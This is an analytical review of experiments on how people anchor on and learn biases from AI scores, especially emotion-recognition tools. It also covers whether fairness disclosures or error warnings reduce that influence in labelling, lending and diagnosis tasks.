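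An unchanged accuracy rate is poor evidence that a tool has no influence. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) analysed an experiment with 290 people using signal detection theory, which measures how well people distinguish two kinds of case separately from how much evidence they need before saying yes. People who received recommendations performed as well as people who used a different kind of decision aid, but they needed less evidence before saying yes and made a different mix of errors. Similarly, a labeller who starts calling more faces angry will catch more of the angry ones and mislabel more of the calm ones. If this happens only with black faces, a gap between groups appears while accuracy may stay the same.

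Neither COMPAS experiment measured a gap between black and white defendants. The second raised or lowered everyone's score, so it shows how people respond to a systematic error, not a demographic bias. The first included a caution about race but compared only overall accuracy, so it could not detect whether the caution narrowed or widened a racial gap. If people give scores the same weight for every defendant, a weight between 0.35 and 0.57 would carry that fraction of a tool's racial gap into their own ratings. Rhue's studies test this directly for emotion scores by having people rate faces with a score in view.

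### Learning the bias

In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) showed people 12 faces at once for half a second and asked whether the group looked more sad or more happy. Each face was a blend of a sad and a happy photograph of the same person, so the researchers knew the right answer, which was "more sad" exactly half the time. The first 50 participants answered "more sad" 53% of the time, a slight bias that came largely from the early trials.

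The researchers then trained an image-recognition network on these people's 5,000 answers. It classified new sets of faces as "more sad" 65% of the time. When they trained the same network on the correct answers, it showed almost no bias, so the bias came from the human labels.

The amplification seems to come from noise in the human labels, which were right only 63% of the time. When labels are that inconsistent, little in the pictures predicts them, so a network can gain some accuracy by giving the more common answer more often. Glickman and Sharot tested this by training the network on two artificial sets of labels, both tilted three percentage points towards "sad". With labels that were otherwise correct, the network's bias was also three points, but with labels that were otherwise random, it classified every set of faces as sad.

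Next, 50 new people did the task. Working alone, they answered "more sad" in 49.9% of the baseline trials on average. Then, in 300 further trials, they gave an answer, saw the network's answer and could change their own. When the network disagreed with them, they switched 33% of the time. More surprisingly, their first answers also shifted, rising to 56.3% "more sad" on average and 61.4% in the last block of trials. They gave these first answers before seeing the network's answer to that set of faces, so anchoring on a particular answer can't explain the shift, and people had instead picked up a general lean towards "sad".

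Glickman and Sharot also varied where the answers came from and what they told people about the source:

| Answers came from | People believed they came from | Switched when the source disagreed | "More sad" first answers in the last block |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | AI | 33% | 61.4% |
| AI | A person | 17% | 55.3% |
| People | AI | 32% | 54.6% |
| People | A person | 11% | No increase over time |

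People switched at least about twice as often when they believed the source was an AI. Trust evidently affects whether people follow a source, so a disclosure that lowers trust might well make them follow it less. It might not stop them from learning the bias, though, because people also picked up some of the network's bias when they thought the source was another person.

Participants only glimpsed the 12 faces, which made the task hard. A labeller who can study one photograph for as long as they like should be surer of their own opinion and may be harder to influence. The bias was also a uniform lean towards "sad" that did not involve demographic groups. For a gap between groups to develop this way, people would have to learn to see one group's faces as sadder or angrier, which is more complicated than learning a uniform bias.

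A separate experiment in the same paper did involve demographic bias. The researchers asked Stable Diffusion, an image generator, for pictures of financial managers, and 85% of the results showed white men. Participants were shown six people, each with a different combination of race and gender, and chose the one most likely to be a financial manager. They chose the white man 32% of the time before seeing the generated pictures and 38% afterwards. Among people who looked at abstract patterns instead, the share went from 28% to 27%. So seeing biased pictures for a second and a half each can shift people's choices by several percentage points, at least briefly.

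People may learn a bias much smaller than the tool's own error. In another experiment, people estimated what percentage of a cloud of dots was moving to the right, alongside an algorithm that overestimated by 25 points on average. They gave their estimates before seeing the algorithm's. After 30 trials, their average overestimate had risen from 0.6 to 2.7 points. In a longer follow-up with only the biased algorithm, it was about 5 points, or a fifth of the algorithm's error. Participants thought the biased algorithm had influenced them less than an accurate one, although the two had changed their judgements by about the same amount. This supports Wilson and Caliskan's concern that people don't notice a tool's influence.

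In the experiments with groups of faces and moving dots, the algorithm stayed on until the end. Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, tested what happens after the tool is removed, using a made-up medical diagnosis task. Participants looked at squares of dark and light cells and used a simple rule to decide whether each "tissue sample" showed a disease. For half the participants, a sample was positive if it had more dark cells than light. A fictitious AI was always wrong about samples with 40% dark cells and 60% light, and always right about the others. The samples it got wrong were harder than most, but people working alone rarely misclassified them.

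In the first experiment, the 169 students misclassified an average of 2.2 of the ten critical samples with the AI and 0.7 without it, with different students in each group. The next two experiments, with about 200 people each, added a second phase. The table shows the error rate on the critical samples.

| Experiment | Order | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | AI, then no AI | 35% | 18% |
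| 2 | No AI throughout | 6% | 5% |
| 3 | AI, then no AI | 37% | 33% |
| 3 | No AI, then AI | 7% | 37% |

In the second experiment, people made half as many errors once the AI was switched off, but still more than three times as many as people who had never used it. In the third, errors hardly fell, even though the screen told people that the AI was off. Vicente and Matute also added new samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells, which have no right answer. People who had used the AI first were more likely to classify these samples in the direction of its mistake.

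Two findings suggest that competence and awareness may not protect reviewers. People who had first done 40 trials alone, with few mistakes, made as many errors as other participants once they began receiving the AI's advice. In the third experiment, 81% of participants said they had noticed errors in that advice. People can evidently notice that a tool makes mistakes without knowing which cases it gets wrong, so disclosing only that it makes errors may add little for those who already know that.

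The variation around the averages is so wide that some people must have copied the AI on most of the critical samples, while many others seldom or never did. Vicente and Matute offer two explanations for the errors that remained. People may need time to start looking carefully again after relying on the AI, or they may have learned a new rule from it. The first problem would wear off with practice, but a learned rule might not. A learned rule would also more easily explain why the errors spread to ambiguous samples.

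The study used a systematic error and didn't involve demographic groups. The paper refers to long-term influence, but the second phase came straight after the first, and Glickman and Sharot didn't test how long their effect lasts either. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026) cites a hint of longer-term influence from real work, a case study of clinicians whose decisions changed after repeated exposure to a model's predictions.

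### When labels go back into training

Developers often use labellers' answers to train or test the next model. If the labellers could see a model's suggestions, its errors can end up in the answers treated as correct.

In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) measured how GPT-4's suggestions affected the answers of 410 crowdworkers on a subjective task. The workers read excerpts from community conversations, most of them about Covid vaccines in New York, and chose the themes that applied, such as "mistrust or skepticism". Five people labelled each excerpt, and a theme counted if at least three chose it. Workers who saw no suggestions chose 40% of the themes that GPT-4 had picked. Workers who saw GPT-4's suggestions chose between 81% and 87% of them, depending on how the suggestions were displayed.

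One version labeled the suggestions "Suggested tags" and another labeled them "Suggested tags from AI". The overlap with GPT-4 was above 80% in both, so telling people that the suggestions came from a machine made little difference. A fairness disclosure would give people much more information than this label. The suggestions didn't save time, but most groups who saw them reported more confidence in their answers.

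GPT-4 scored much higher when it was evaluated against the labels of workers who had seen its suggestions. Schroeder and colleagues calculated its F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a model applies wrong labels or misses right ones. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against the labels of unassisted workers and 0.79 against those of workers who had seen its suggestions. The model was the same, but the workers' labels had moved closer to its own. A developer who tested an emotion classifier this way could conclude that it was accurate, and perhaps fair, because the labellers had copied its errors.

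Researchers often treat agreement between labellers as a sign of good labels, which can make this worse because people who see the same suggestion agree more often whether or not it is right. Suggestions also change the content of the labels. Unassisted workers found the theme "basing decisions on data" in 4 of the 200 excerpts, and workers with suggestions found it in 19. Someone studying why people get vaccinated would draw different conclusions from the two sets of labels.

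Crowdworkers may be easier to sway than people who know the subject, and newer models may make better suggestions than GPT-4. Some of the shift in labels could be improvement, since the majority of people working without the model isn't always right about a subjective theme. But anyone using the model to improve labels needed to check its suggestions against something other than labels those suggestions had influenced.

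People may leave an AI's errors uncorrected even when they can check the right answer. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), 2,784 participants checked figures that an AI had extracted from companies' tables of greenhouse gas emissions. They could compare each figure with the table, but those with a favourable view of AI left more errors uncorrected. Participants also corrected fewer errors when they had to supply the right figure for any they flagged, apparently because accepting the AI's figure was less work. A labelling platform that requires extra work only when someone disagrees with the software may therefore be keeping the software's mistakes in its labels.

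Whether a group gap grows or shrinks as it goes round this loop depends on how faithfully a new model reproduces its labels. Suppose that every label comes from people who can see the current tool's scores, and that developers train the next tool only on those labels. Let h be the labellers' own gap, g the current tool's gap and w the anchor weight. Let a be the amplification, meaning the new tool's gap divided by the gap in its training labels. Then

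new tool's gap = a × [(1 − w)h + w·g]

If labellers are fair (h = 0), the tool has a 10-point gap and the weight (w) is 0.4, the labels have a 4-point gap. If each new tool copies its labels exactly (a = 1), the next tool has a 4-point gap, the one after that has a 1.6-point gap, and the gap keeps shrinking toward zero. With fair labellers, the gap grows only if a × w is more than 1, which at this weight requires an amplification (a) above 2.5.

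Glickman and Sharot's network increased a human lean of about 3 points to about 15, an amplification of 5. At that rate, the 10-point gap would grow to 20 and then 40. But their labels were very noisy, and the amplification disappeared when the labels were accurate apart from a small tilt. They also measured a lean that applied to all faces, not a gap between groups. So the loop is most dangerous where labellers are often wrong or inconsistent, as they may well be with natural expressions of anger. Nobody has measured a and w together for emotion scores and race.

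The calculation also assumes that the labellers stay fair. If they learn the tool's bias, h rises, and hiding the scores later won't immediately reverse the increase. If they were biased to begin with, a loop without amplification settles at their own gap instead of at zero.

Labellers' own errors differ between groups. *Automatic Classifiers Underdetect Emotions Expressed by Men* (2026) reports that emotion classifiers for text make more errors on men's writing than on women's, and examines human labels as a possible cause. In a set of 1,001 short descriptions of emotional events, labellers working without AI chose the wrong emotion for 27.8% of the men's descriptions and 23.6% of the women's. These error rates don't show which emotions the labellers wrongly attributed to men, but they suggest that some of the classifiers' gap was already present in labels made without AI. To separate labellers'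 own errors from those caused by seeing a score, developers need to keep some labels from people who never saw one.

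## Telling labellers that the scores are unfair: the studies of faces and emotions

Rhue's 2018 audit measured the skew in emotion scores but not how that skew affects people who see the scores. *Beauty's in the AI of the Beholder* (Rhue, 2019) began to test that effect, using scores for beauty and age. A later experiment used emotion scores and told labellers how fair or unfair the scores were, so it is the most direct test of a fairness disclosure in emotion recognition.

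### Beauty and age

The 2019 study used press photographs of 26 contestants in the 2018 Miss America pageant, all smiling and in full makeup. Because the photographs were similar, features other than skin tone were less likely to explain differences in the scores. Face++, one of the services in Rhue's audit, rated each woman's beauty from 0 to 100 and estimated her age. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, then judged the same photographs. Some saw the Face++ figure first and others didn't. Each photograph received five ratings in each condition, for a total of 130 ratings per condition.

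| | Beauty (points) | Age (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Face++ average | 80.1 | 31.6 |
| People's average without the Face++ figure | 70.5 | 30.0 |
| People's average with it | 73.9 | 30.9 |
| Average distance from Face++ without the figure | 13.8 | 6.3 |
| Average distance from Face++ with it | 10.0 | 3.9 |

People who saw the beauty score moved towards it. Their average started 9.6 points away and rose by 3.5, so the anchor weight was about 0.36, which happens to be the same as in Tversky and Kahneman's wheel experiment.

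A skin-tone gap also appeared when people saw the score. Rhue sorted the contestants into the six skin types of the Fitzpatrick scale, from lightest to darkest. When people rated beauty without the score, their ratings fell by 0.6 points for each step towards darker skin, a fall statistically indistinguishable from zero. When they saw the score, ratings fell by a further 2.56 points per step, or 3.2 points in total. Rhue concludes that for a subjective measure like beauty, "bias is contagious".

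The evidence for a gap in the tool itself is weak. The Face++ scores fell by 1.7 points per step, but with just 26 faces this was significant only at the 10% level (p = 0.076). The study also doesn't show that the unaided raters were fair, because the margin of error around their 0.6-point gap is wide enough to include a gap as large as the tool's.

Simple anchoring also can't explain a gap of 3.2 points. If people blend their own judgement with the tool's, their final gap should lie between their own gap of 0.6 and the tool's 1.7, or at about 1.0 if they give the tool a weight of 0.36. The estimate is imprecise, though, so chance could account for much of the excess.

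Another possibility is that people gave the scores more weight when the contestant had lighter skin. Face++ rated the women almost ten points higher than people did. Accepting these higher scores for light-skinned women and ignoring them for dark-skinned women would create a gap even if the scores were fair. In Rhue's estimates, seeing the score brought ratings about 6.5 points closer to Face++ for the lightest skin type and made almost no difference for the darkest, although this trend, too, was significant only at the 10% level. If people did use the scores this way, correcting the scores would not have removed the whole gap.

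Rhue's skin types may partly reflect the contestants' race. *Colorimetric skin tone scale for improved accuracy and reduced perceptual bias* (2024) reports that perceived race strongly affects how people rate others' skin tone, and that even using about 250 diverse raters per image didn't remove this bias.

People probably anchored on both the beauty scores and the age estimates, although Rhue also concludes that they anchored only on beauty, perhaps because age has a right answer. In the table's averages, seeing the Face++ estimate cut the distance between people's guesses and the tool's by 39% for age and 28% for beauty. Rhue seems to have reached a different conclusion because the two were analysed differently. The outcome for beauty was the size of the distance from Face++, while for age it was the signed difference, so guesses above and below the tool's estimate cancelled out. Following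 the age estimates probably made people slightly less accurate, as their average error was 8.0 years without the estimate and nearly 9.0 with it.

### Disclosing the average error

Another group of workers saw the age estimate together with Face++'s average error across all the photographs. Rhue didn't try this for beauty, because beauty has no true value to calculate an error from. The study therefore tested disclosure only for age, and not for beauty, where people had picked up a skin-tone gap.

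According to the paper's abstract, people who learned the error rate reduced their own error. The regression behind this claim gives a more complicated answer:

change in a person's error = −2.43 + 0.22 × Face++'s error on that photograph

Both errors are in years. By this formula, the disclosure reduced a person's error by about 1.3 years when Face++ was wrong by 5 years. It had no effect when Face++ was wrong by about 11 years, and beyond that it made people less accurate, adding about 0.9 years to their error when Face++ was wrong by 15. At Face++'s average error of 9.6 years, the formula predicts an improvement of only 0.3 years. A simpler regression, without the second term, puts the average effect at 0.27 years, which is well within the margin of error. So there is no good evidence that the disclosure made people more accurate overall.

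The warning helped with the tool's better estimates but did harm with its worst, which are the ones a useful warning would protect people from most.

One reason may be that an average error doesn't show whether the estimates are too high or too low. The contestants were about 22 on average and Face++ put them at nearly 32, so people who saw its estimates should have guessed much lower, but the median guess was 30 with the estimate alone and 31 with the error disclosure. Some workers may have taken the disclosure to mean that the women could be ten years older than the estimate. The average guess in the disclosure group was 40.6, so a few people must have given implausibly high answers, which is another reason to give this result little weight.

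### Emotion scores with fairness measures

Rhue (2024; first published online in 2023) then studied emotion recognition in *The Anchoring Effect, Algorithmic Fairness, and the Limits of Information Transparency*. Three commercial tools and a group of human labellers identified emotions in two sets of face images. The labellers received the tools' scores and measures of how fair the scoring was.

The three tools were probably Amazon Rekognition, Face++ and Microsoft's service, because The Star's *US professor wants to expose the hidden bias in AI* (2022) names them as the tools Rhue had recently audited. Microsoft has since withdrawn its emotion scores, and current products may have different gaps, but people's reactions to a score and a warning have probably changed less.

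Rhue judged both the tools and the labellers by their inference inconsistencies, such as a high anger score for a broad smile.

This method can reveal a bias that average scores hide. In *Is Race a Factor in Facial Recognition Tech?* (Smith Brain Trust, 2022), an article from Rhue's business school, Rhue described research suggesting that African Americans often have to exaggerate positive emotions to seem as positive as other people. If black sales staff smile more broadly for this reason, a tool that underrates their smiles might give them the same average happiness score as white staff. A disclosure that compared only averages would then make the tool seem fair, whereas comparing people with equally broad smiles would reveal the gap in their scores.

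The emotion study's main result was that labellers could still rely on the scores, and repeat the scores' inconsistencies, even when they also had the fairness measures.

The scores had less influence when the emotion was easier to recognise. Happiness is usually the easiest, and a labeller who sees an obvious smile has little need for a score. *Age similarities in the anchoring effect in emotion intensity judgment* reports a similar pattern in an experiment with younger and older adults. Both groups anchored more strongly when they were judging negative emotions or when the anchor was relevant to the judgement, and older adults anchored about as much as younger adults.

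The tools do worst on natural expressions of anger, fear and sadness, and people seem to rely on a score most when the emotion is negative or hard to read. This makes anger scores a particular concern. A company that tested its labellers mainly on smiling faces could easily conclude that they were resisting the tool's errors.

Anchoring also depended on the type of inconsistency, perhaps because some wrong labels are easier to reject than others. Few people would accept that a beaming face is angry, but many might accept that a slight smile is contemptuous. The racial gap in Microsoft's contempt scores, which appeared only on ambiguous faces, would be hard to spot for the same reason.

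*Unconscious Other's Impression Changer* (Futami, Yanase and colleagues, 2022) provides independent evidence that skewed emotion scores influence people. The researchers built a display that showed a score from 0 to 100, with matching text and icons, for a person in a video, and deliberately made it too positive or too negative. For example, an expression that people had rated at 50 might be shown as 90 in the positive version and 25 in the negative one. In the first experiment, 44 Japanese students watched someone with negative expressions. Across the experiments, viewers' impressions moved in the direction of the skew, including how they judged the person's words and actions as well as their emotions. An inflated anger score in a job interview could therefore change how a recruiter judges the applicant's answers. However, the experiments didn't involve demographic groups or disclosures.

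In Rhue's emotion study, the effect of the disclosure differed between emotions. Rhue found no evidence of selective anchoring, and some evidence that the disclosure made labellers' own answers less consistent with the expressions.

The second finding needs some care, because selective anchoring is hard to detect. Researchers can test whether a disclosure reduces reliance on a tool by comparing ratings made with and without the disclosure. To test whether it reduces reliance more for one group of faces, they have to measure that change separately for each group and compare the results. With the same total number of ratings, divided equally, the second estimate has four times the variance, so detecting an effect of the same size takes about four times as many ratings. Researchers could therefore miss a small amount of selective anchoring. But a small amount would not close much of a gap, and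 a lack of data doesn't explain why some labels seem to have got worse.

No other team seems to have repeated the disclosure test with emotion scores by late 2026, so these findings rest on a single study.

Finally, the three tools' scores differed so much that Rhue takes this as a reason to doubt emotion recognition in general. Very different scores for the same face can't all be right. The differences also complicate disclosure, because a fairness figure for one product may be false for another. This may be especially true of race. The results from the two recognition models in *Unmasking LAION-5B* showed the same main gender differences, but the links between emotion and race depended on the model. An organisation that switched suppliers, or perhaps just installed an update, would have to measure the racial gap again.

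### Fairness figures without a ground truth

Someone writing a disclosure about age estimates can check the estimates against the contestants' birthdays. Emotions have no such record, so the writer must choose what to compare the scores with, and that choice can determine whether the tool looks fair.

Suppose a tool gives group A an average anger score of 40 and group B an average of 30. All the numbers in this table are invented.

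| Standard of comparison | Group A | Group B | Tool overstates A by | Tool overstates B by | Gap to disclose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured facial expression | 30 | 30 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Other people's ratings | 36 | 30 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| People's own reports | 20 | 10 | 20 | 20 | 0 |

The same scores could justify telling labellers that the tool has a large gap, a modest gap or none.

These standards differ in practice. *I'm Not Mad, Just Focused* (2026) examines AI models that describe the emotions of people working with robots. Descriptions from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored an average of 0.86 against outside observers' labels, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. In a second study, a model's descriptions matched participants' own reports less well. The two studies used different tasks, but the researchers think the gap is more likely to arise because a model that sees only what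 an observer sees will judge as an observer does.

Observers' ratings can themselves be racially biased. Khan and Stinson cite research in which people judged facial expressions more negatively when they saw the person as a racial "other". If a tool has learned this bias and its fairness is measured against the same kind of ratings, much of the bias will not appear in the disclosed fairness figure.

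The choice of annotators matters too. *ARBEE* (2018), a project on recognising emotion from body movements, tested whether annotators' backgrounds affected their labels for a set of control videos. For broad ratings, such as how pleasant or intense an emotion was, annotators' ethnicity made a clear difference in 13 of 27 tests. Gender and age did so in fewer than 8 of 54. Two companies could therefore test the same product with different annotators and honestly publish different fairness figures.

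Combining many people's answers doesn't necessarily solve this. In *When is the 'ground truth' not quite the whole truth?*, Kucharski looked at a collection of written statements with emotion labels. One statement's official label was an emotion that most annotators had not chosen, which can happen when people divide their votes among many emotions. Individual annotators also tended to match the consensus poorly, so a labeller who disagrees with it isn't necessarily making a mistake.

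People's own reports of their feelings avoid observers' biases, but they are a strange standard for software that analyses only faces. The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett says in Northeastern University's *‘Emotion detection’ AI is a $20 billion industry* that people make the expected expression, such as smiling when happy, only about 20 to 30 percent of the time. Judged against self-reports, a tool that classified every expression correctly would still often be wrong about feelings. If some groups showed their feelings more openly than others, that difference would look like bias in the tool.

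Some researchers give more authority to people who know the group being labelled. *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* compares the accuracy of emotion models on tweets in African American Vernacular English and in General American English, measured against "community-informed" labels. This is sensible for a dialect that outsiders may misread. Developers could do something similar for faces, although members of a group can also disagree about an expression.

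Rhue's use of inference inconsistency avoids the question of what people feel, but it still requires a rule about which labels fit which expressions, and that rule is clearer for some emotions than for others. Most people would accept that a broad smile shouldn't count as anger, but it is far less clear how much anger a lowered brow shows. The method is therefore most convincing for happiness, the emotion labellers need the least help with.

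A disclosure is also easier to dismiss when there is no ground truth. In the beauty study, Rhue notes that some people would say a gap in the scores reflects a real difference in attractiveness, and no independent measure could settle the argument. A labeller who is told that a tool overstates black people's anger may decide that a face does look angry and keep the score.

### Why the disclosure may have failed

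Labellers may not have known which way to correct. The age experiment shows how this can happen: people learned the size of the average error and still didn't lower their guesses. A fairness measure can be even harder to use, because labellers may learn from it that the scores differ between groups but not which group's scores are wrong. If this was the problem, a statement such as "this tool rates black faces ten points too angry" should work better than a general fairness measure, though it could also lead labellers to over-correct.

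Or the labellers may have started to distrust all the scores. *To Err Is AI!* (2024) reports an experiment, outside emotion recognition, on whether debugging an AI system would teach 234 people when to rely on it. They relied on it less afterwards, but not more appropriately. The researchers suspect that seeing its weaknesses early put people off. If fairness measures have the same effect, labellers would discount the scores for every group alike, which fits the lack of selective anchoring.

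Some labellers may have tried to correct the scores and done it badly, for instance by adjusting the wrong emotion or adjusting too far. This is a likelier explanation than uniform discounting for why labels became less consistent with the expressions. When people give a tool less weight, their answers move back towards what they would have said alone, which should make the labels worse only if the tool had been better than the labellers at those faces. That is possible for some emotions, but people are generally good at reading faces, and the tools often aren't.

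Labellers could have discounted the scores equally for every group even though the results varied by emotion. For example, they could have distrusted all anger scores and trusted all happiness scores, regardless of group. The fairness measures could have caused this if they were reassuring about one emotion and alarming about another.

The effect of information about a tool can also depend on whether the tool's answer is what people expected. *What Are You Hiding?* (2018) tested this with a system that judges whether a person's written account of an experience is positive or negative. Transparency about the system made people think it less accurate when its answer was what they expected, but made their opinion of it fall less when the answer surprised them. The study measured opinions of the system, not labels, and the transparency wasn't about fairness. But if labellers react in the same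 way, a disclosure could reduce their trust in scores that look right and protect their trust in scores that look wrong, which is the opposite of what they need.

To test whether the lack of a ground truth is the main obstacle to disclosure, a study could put identical computer-generated expressions on faces of different races and tell only some of the labellers that the expressions are identical. Those labellers would have a clear standard for correcting the scores, so if they still failed to correct them, the missing ground truth could not be the whole explanation. Comparing emotions would be a weaker test. Disclosure should work best for happiness if the missing ground truth is the main obstacle, because labellers can check the score against a visible smile, but they also anchor less on easy emotions and so have less to correct.

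Labellers may also have had reasons to keep following the scores. Collins, in *Is following AI advice “anchoring bias”?*, questions whether researchers should use that term, and cites work suggesting that starting from a given number and adjusting it can be the best strategy once the effort of thinking is taken into account. A labeller could accept that a tool is unfair to one group and still reasonably believe that it is right about most faces. Online workers may also assume that the people paying them want answers close to the scores.

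A disclosure may reduce people's trust in a tool without stopping them from anchoring on its scores. Futami and colleagues cite earlier research in which anchoring persisted despite expertise, advance warnings and rewards for accuracy. Rhue's labellers could have been anchoring in this sense, trusting the tool, or both. Researchers could separate the two by showing some labellers a number and telling them it is random. Any pull towards that number would have to be anchoring.

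## Disclosures and warnings in lending, diagnosis and parole

Emotion ratings can't be checked against a correct answer, so it is hard to tell why the fairness measures in Rhue's emotion study failed to produce selective anchoring. Lending, diagnosis and parole decisions are easier to study because the outcome is on record or the experimenters can set it in advance. Experiments on these decisions have also tried different kinds of disclosure, from the exact gap between men and women to a general warning that AI makes mistakes.

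### Loan decisions

Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, gave people something close to a complete fairness disclosure. In the study, 350 online volunteers in the United States judged whether applicants for small loans would repay on time. The applications came from Prosper, a US lending website, and showed the size and purpose of the loan and the applicant's occupation, employment status and state. The researchers added one invented detail about each applicant, showing some participants a gender and others a college. Some of the colleges were women's colleges, so the AI could mark women down without any record of their gender by using college as a proxy, or stand-in, for it.

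The researchers built a biased AI by assigning genders so that 40% of the women and 60% of the men had repaid on time, then training a simple model on the records. Each participant judged ten applicants while seeing the AI's predictions, read the disclosure, and judged ten more. In both sets, the AI predicted that three of the five men and two of the five women would repay on time.

The disclosure gave these rates and stated that the AI accepted women at about 65% of the men's rate. It also explained the "80% rule" from US employment guidelines, which treats a ratio below 80% as evidence of discrimination. In the college version, some participants also saw which colleges had mostly female students. The others learned only that AI can discriminate through proxies, such as zip codes for race.

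About 60% of participants had an explanatory bar chart beside every prediction that showed how far each detail had pushed the AI towards "on time" or "late". Goyal and colleagues measured fairness by demographic parity, which here means women's acceptance rate divided by men's. The AI's own parity was 0.67, and equal rates would give 1.

The table compares each group's second ten decisions with its first ten. Changes in acceptance are in percentage points, and asterisks mark statistically significant results.

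| Detail shown | Bar charts? | Disclosure | Women's acceptance | Men's acceptance | Parity | Rated the AI less fair? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | No | Gap | +6 | 0 | +0.09 | No |
| College | No | Gap | +3 | +1 | +0.04 | No |
| College | No | Gap and women's colleges | +8 | +1 | +0.06 | Yes* |
| Gender | Yes | Gap | +8* | +2 | +0.09 | No |
| College | Yes | Gap | +7* | 0 | +0.10* | Yes* |
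| College | Yes | Gap and women's colleges | +10* | −3 | +0.16* | Yes* |

Without bar charts, learning about the gap did not significantly change people's decisions or how fair they thought the AI was. People who also learned which colleges were women's colleges rated the AI as less fair, but their decisions did not become significantly fairer. Goyal and colleagues suggest that these people knew the AI was biased but couldn't tell which predictions to overturn.

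These null results are weaker than they look because each group without charts had only 45 to 51 people, and the margin of error on each change in parity was about ±0.1. When gender was shown, parity rose by 0.09 both with and without charts. A disclosure alone may therefore have narrowed the AI's gap without the experiment detecting it.

With bar charts, the disclosure had clearer effects. When the bias ran through colleges, people became more aware of it and their decisions became fairer. When the AI used gender openly, the charts had already lowered its fairness rating by 0.9 points on a five-point scale, and the disclosure didn't lower it further. Participants did accept more women, but parity didn't improve significantly, partly because they also accepted slightly more men. (The p-value was 0.046. The researchers required 0.0175 because they ran so many tests.)

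But before any disclosure, people who saw the bar charts accepted fewer women than people who didn't, by 13 points when they saw applicants' gender and 7 points when they saw applicants' colleges. The charts seem to have given them reasons to agree with the AI. One participant turned down an applicant from a women's college for not having gone to "a good college". The disclosure mostly offset this effect. People who had both charts and a disclosure did no better on parity than people who had neither, with differences of between −0.03 and +0.03. On this evidence, a lender that shows its staff only the AI's predictions would have no reason to add both charts and a disclosure.

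With charts, disclosure raised women's acceptance and left men's almost unchanged. This looks like selective anchoring, but uniform discounting can also produce it. Suppose people deciding alone would accept 60% of the men and 60% of the women. The AI accepts 60% of the men and 40% of the women, so relying on it less would leave men's acceptance unchanged and raise women's from near 40% towards 60%. Nobody in the experiment judged a full set of applicants without the AI, so the participants' unaided acceptance rates are unknown.

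The size of the change suggests some selective anchoring. The AI's gap was 20 points. If people had no gap of their own and discounted the AI equally for everyone, their anchor weight would have to fall by 0.35 to narrow the gap by 7 points, and by 0.65 to narrow it by 13 points, the change in the last row of the table. A fall of 0.65 is very large for a weight that can't exceed 1, and trust in the AI fell by only about a third of a point on five-point scales. Several participants also objected specifically to the weight the AI gave to women's colleges, which supports this reading.

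Some of the improvement may not have come from the disclosure. Every participant received one, so we can't tell how the second ten decisions would have gone without it. Practice could have changed them, and so could the survey after the first ten, which asked whether the AI was fair to both genders. The changes were also small in absolute terms, since a rise of 7 to 10 percentage points among five women is one extra acceptance for every two or three participants.

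Accuracy fell by one or two percentage points in the college version with charts. The researchers had invented the link between gender and late repayment and included it in their estimate of the right answers, so accepting more women tended to count as a mistake. The drop is therefore little evidence that fairness reduces accuracy in general.

Participants' comments show other reasons a disclosure can fail. Some people couldn't remember which colleges were women's colleges. Others recognised the bias but chose "neutral", which the analysis counted as agreeing with the AI. One person accepted the disclosure but reasoned that "if the AI is discriminating it probably has a good reason to."

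### Warnings about errors in diagnosis

The loan disclosures described a gap between groups. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, tested simpler messages without information about groups. They reused the made-up diagnosis task from their 2023 study, in which a simple rule gives the right answer but a fictitious AI is always wrong about one kind of sample. People classified 60 samples with the AI, then 25 without it.

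In the first experiment, 175 Spanish-speaking students used the AI. One group learned that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, another that 80% were correct, and a third received no figure. The second and third experiments, with 198 and 243 online volunteers, replaced the figures with a general warning that AI systems "can also be biased and make erroneous recommendations". The table shows how often people misclassified the kind of sample that the AI always got wrong.

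| Experiment | Message | Errors while the AI was on | Errors after it was off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 29% | 19% |
| 1 | "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| 1 | "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| 2 | None | 30% | 28% |
| 2 | General warning | 17% | 14% |
| 3 | None | 35% | 24% |
| 3 | General warning | 32% | 15% |
| 3 | General warning, but no AI at any point | 4% | 6% |

The first experiment found no significant difference between the messages "20% wrong" and "80% correct", although "20% wrong" seemed to work much better. The only significant difference between groups was between "20% wrong" and no message, and only in the second half of the period with the AI. Once the AI was off, no group differed significantly from any other. Vicente and Matute recommend highlighting the error rate, but these results don't establish that doing so works better than stating the accuracy rate.

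The messages more likely worked by making people look at each sample more carefully than by correcting their beliefs about the AI's accuracy. The AI's true error rate was 16.7%, which the researchers had rounded to 20%. Students who received no figure guessed afterwards that 22% of its advice was wrong, closer to the truth than either of the other groups, yet they made the most mistakes. Students who had read that the AI was 80% correct guessed 35%.

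Careful looking also explains why the warned students didn't reject good advice. All three groups made similarly few errors on samples where the AI was right. The students could ignore the AI and still get the correct answer by applying the rule. A labeller who stops relying on a score for a difficult face has no such rule to apply.

The general warning significantly reduced errors in the second experiment, but in the third it made almost no difference while the AI was on. Vicente and Matute emphasise that after they switched the AI off, people who had used it without a warning still made significantly more errors than people who had never used it, while warned people did not. But the difference between the warned and unwarned groups wasn't itself significant, so this is weak evidence that the warning caused the improvement.

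In a rough pooling of the two experiments, weighted by group size, warned people made errors on 24% of the critical samples while the AI was on, compared with 32% for unwarned people. After the AI was turned off, the error rates were 14% and 26%. A general warning therefore probably helps, and it may protect people more from learning a bias than from following it.

Even with the warning, people who had the AI in the third experiment made eight times as many errors on the critical samples as people who never had it. The warning also didn't detectably stop the AI's bias from spreading to the ambiguous samples, which had equal numbers of dark and light cells. Looking harder at these doesn't help, and in this respect they resemble ambiguous faces more than the other samples do.

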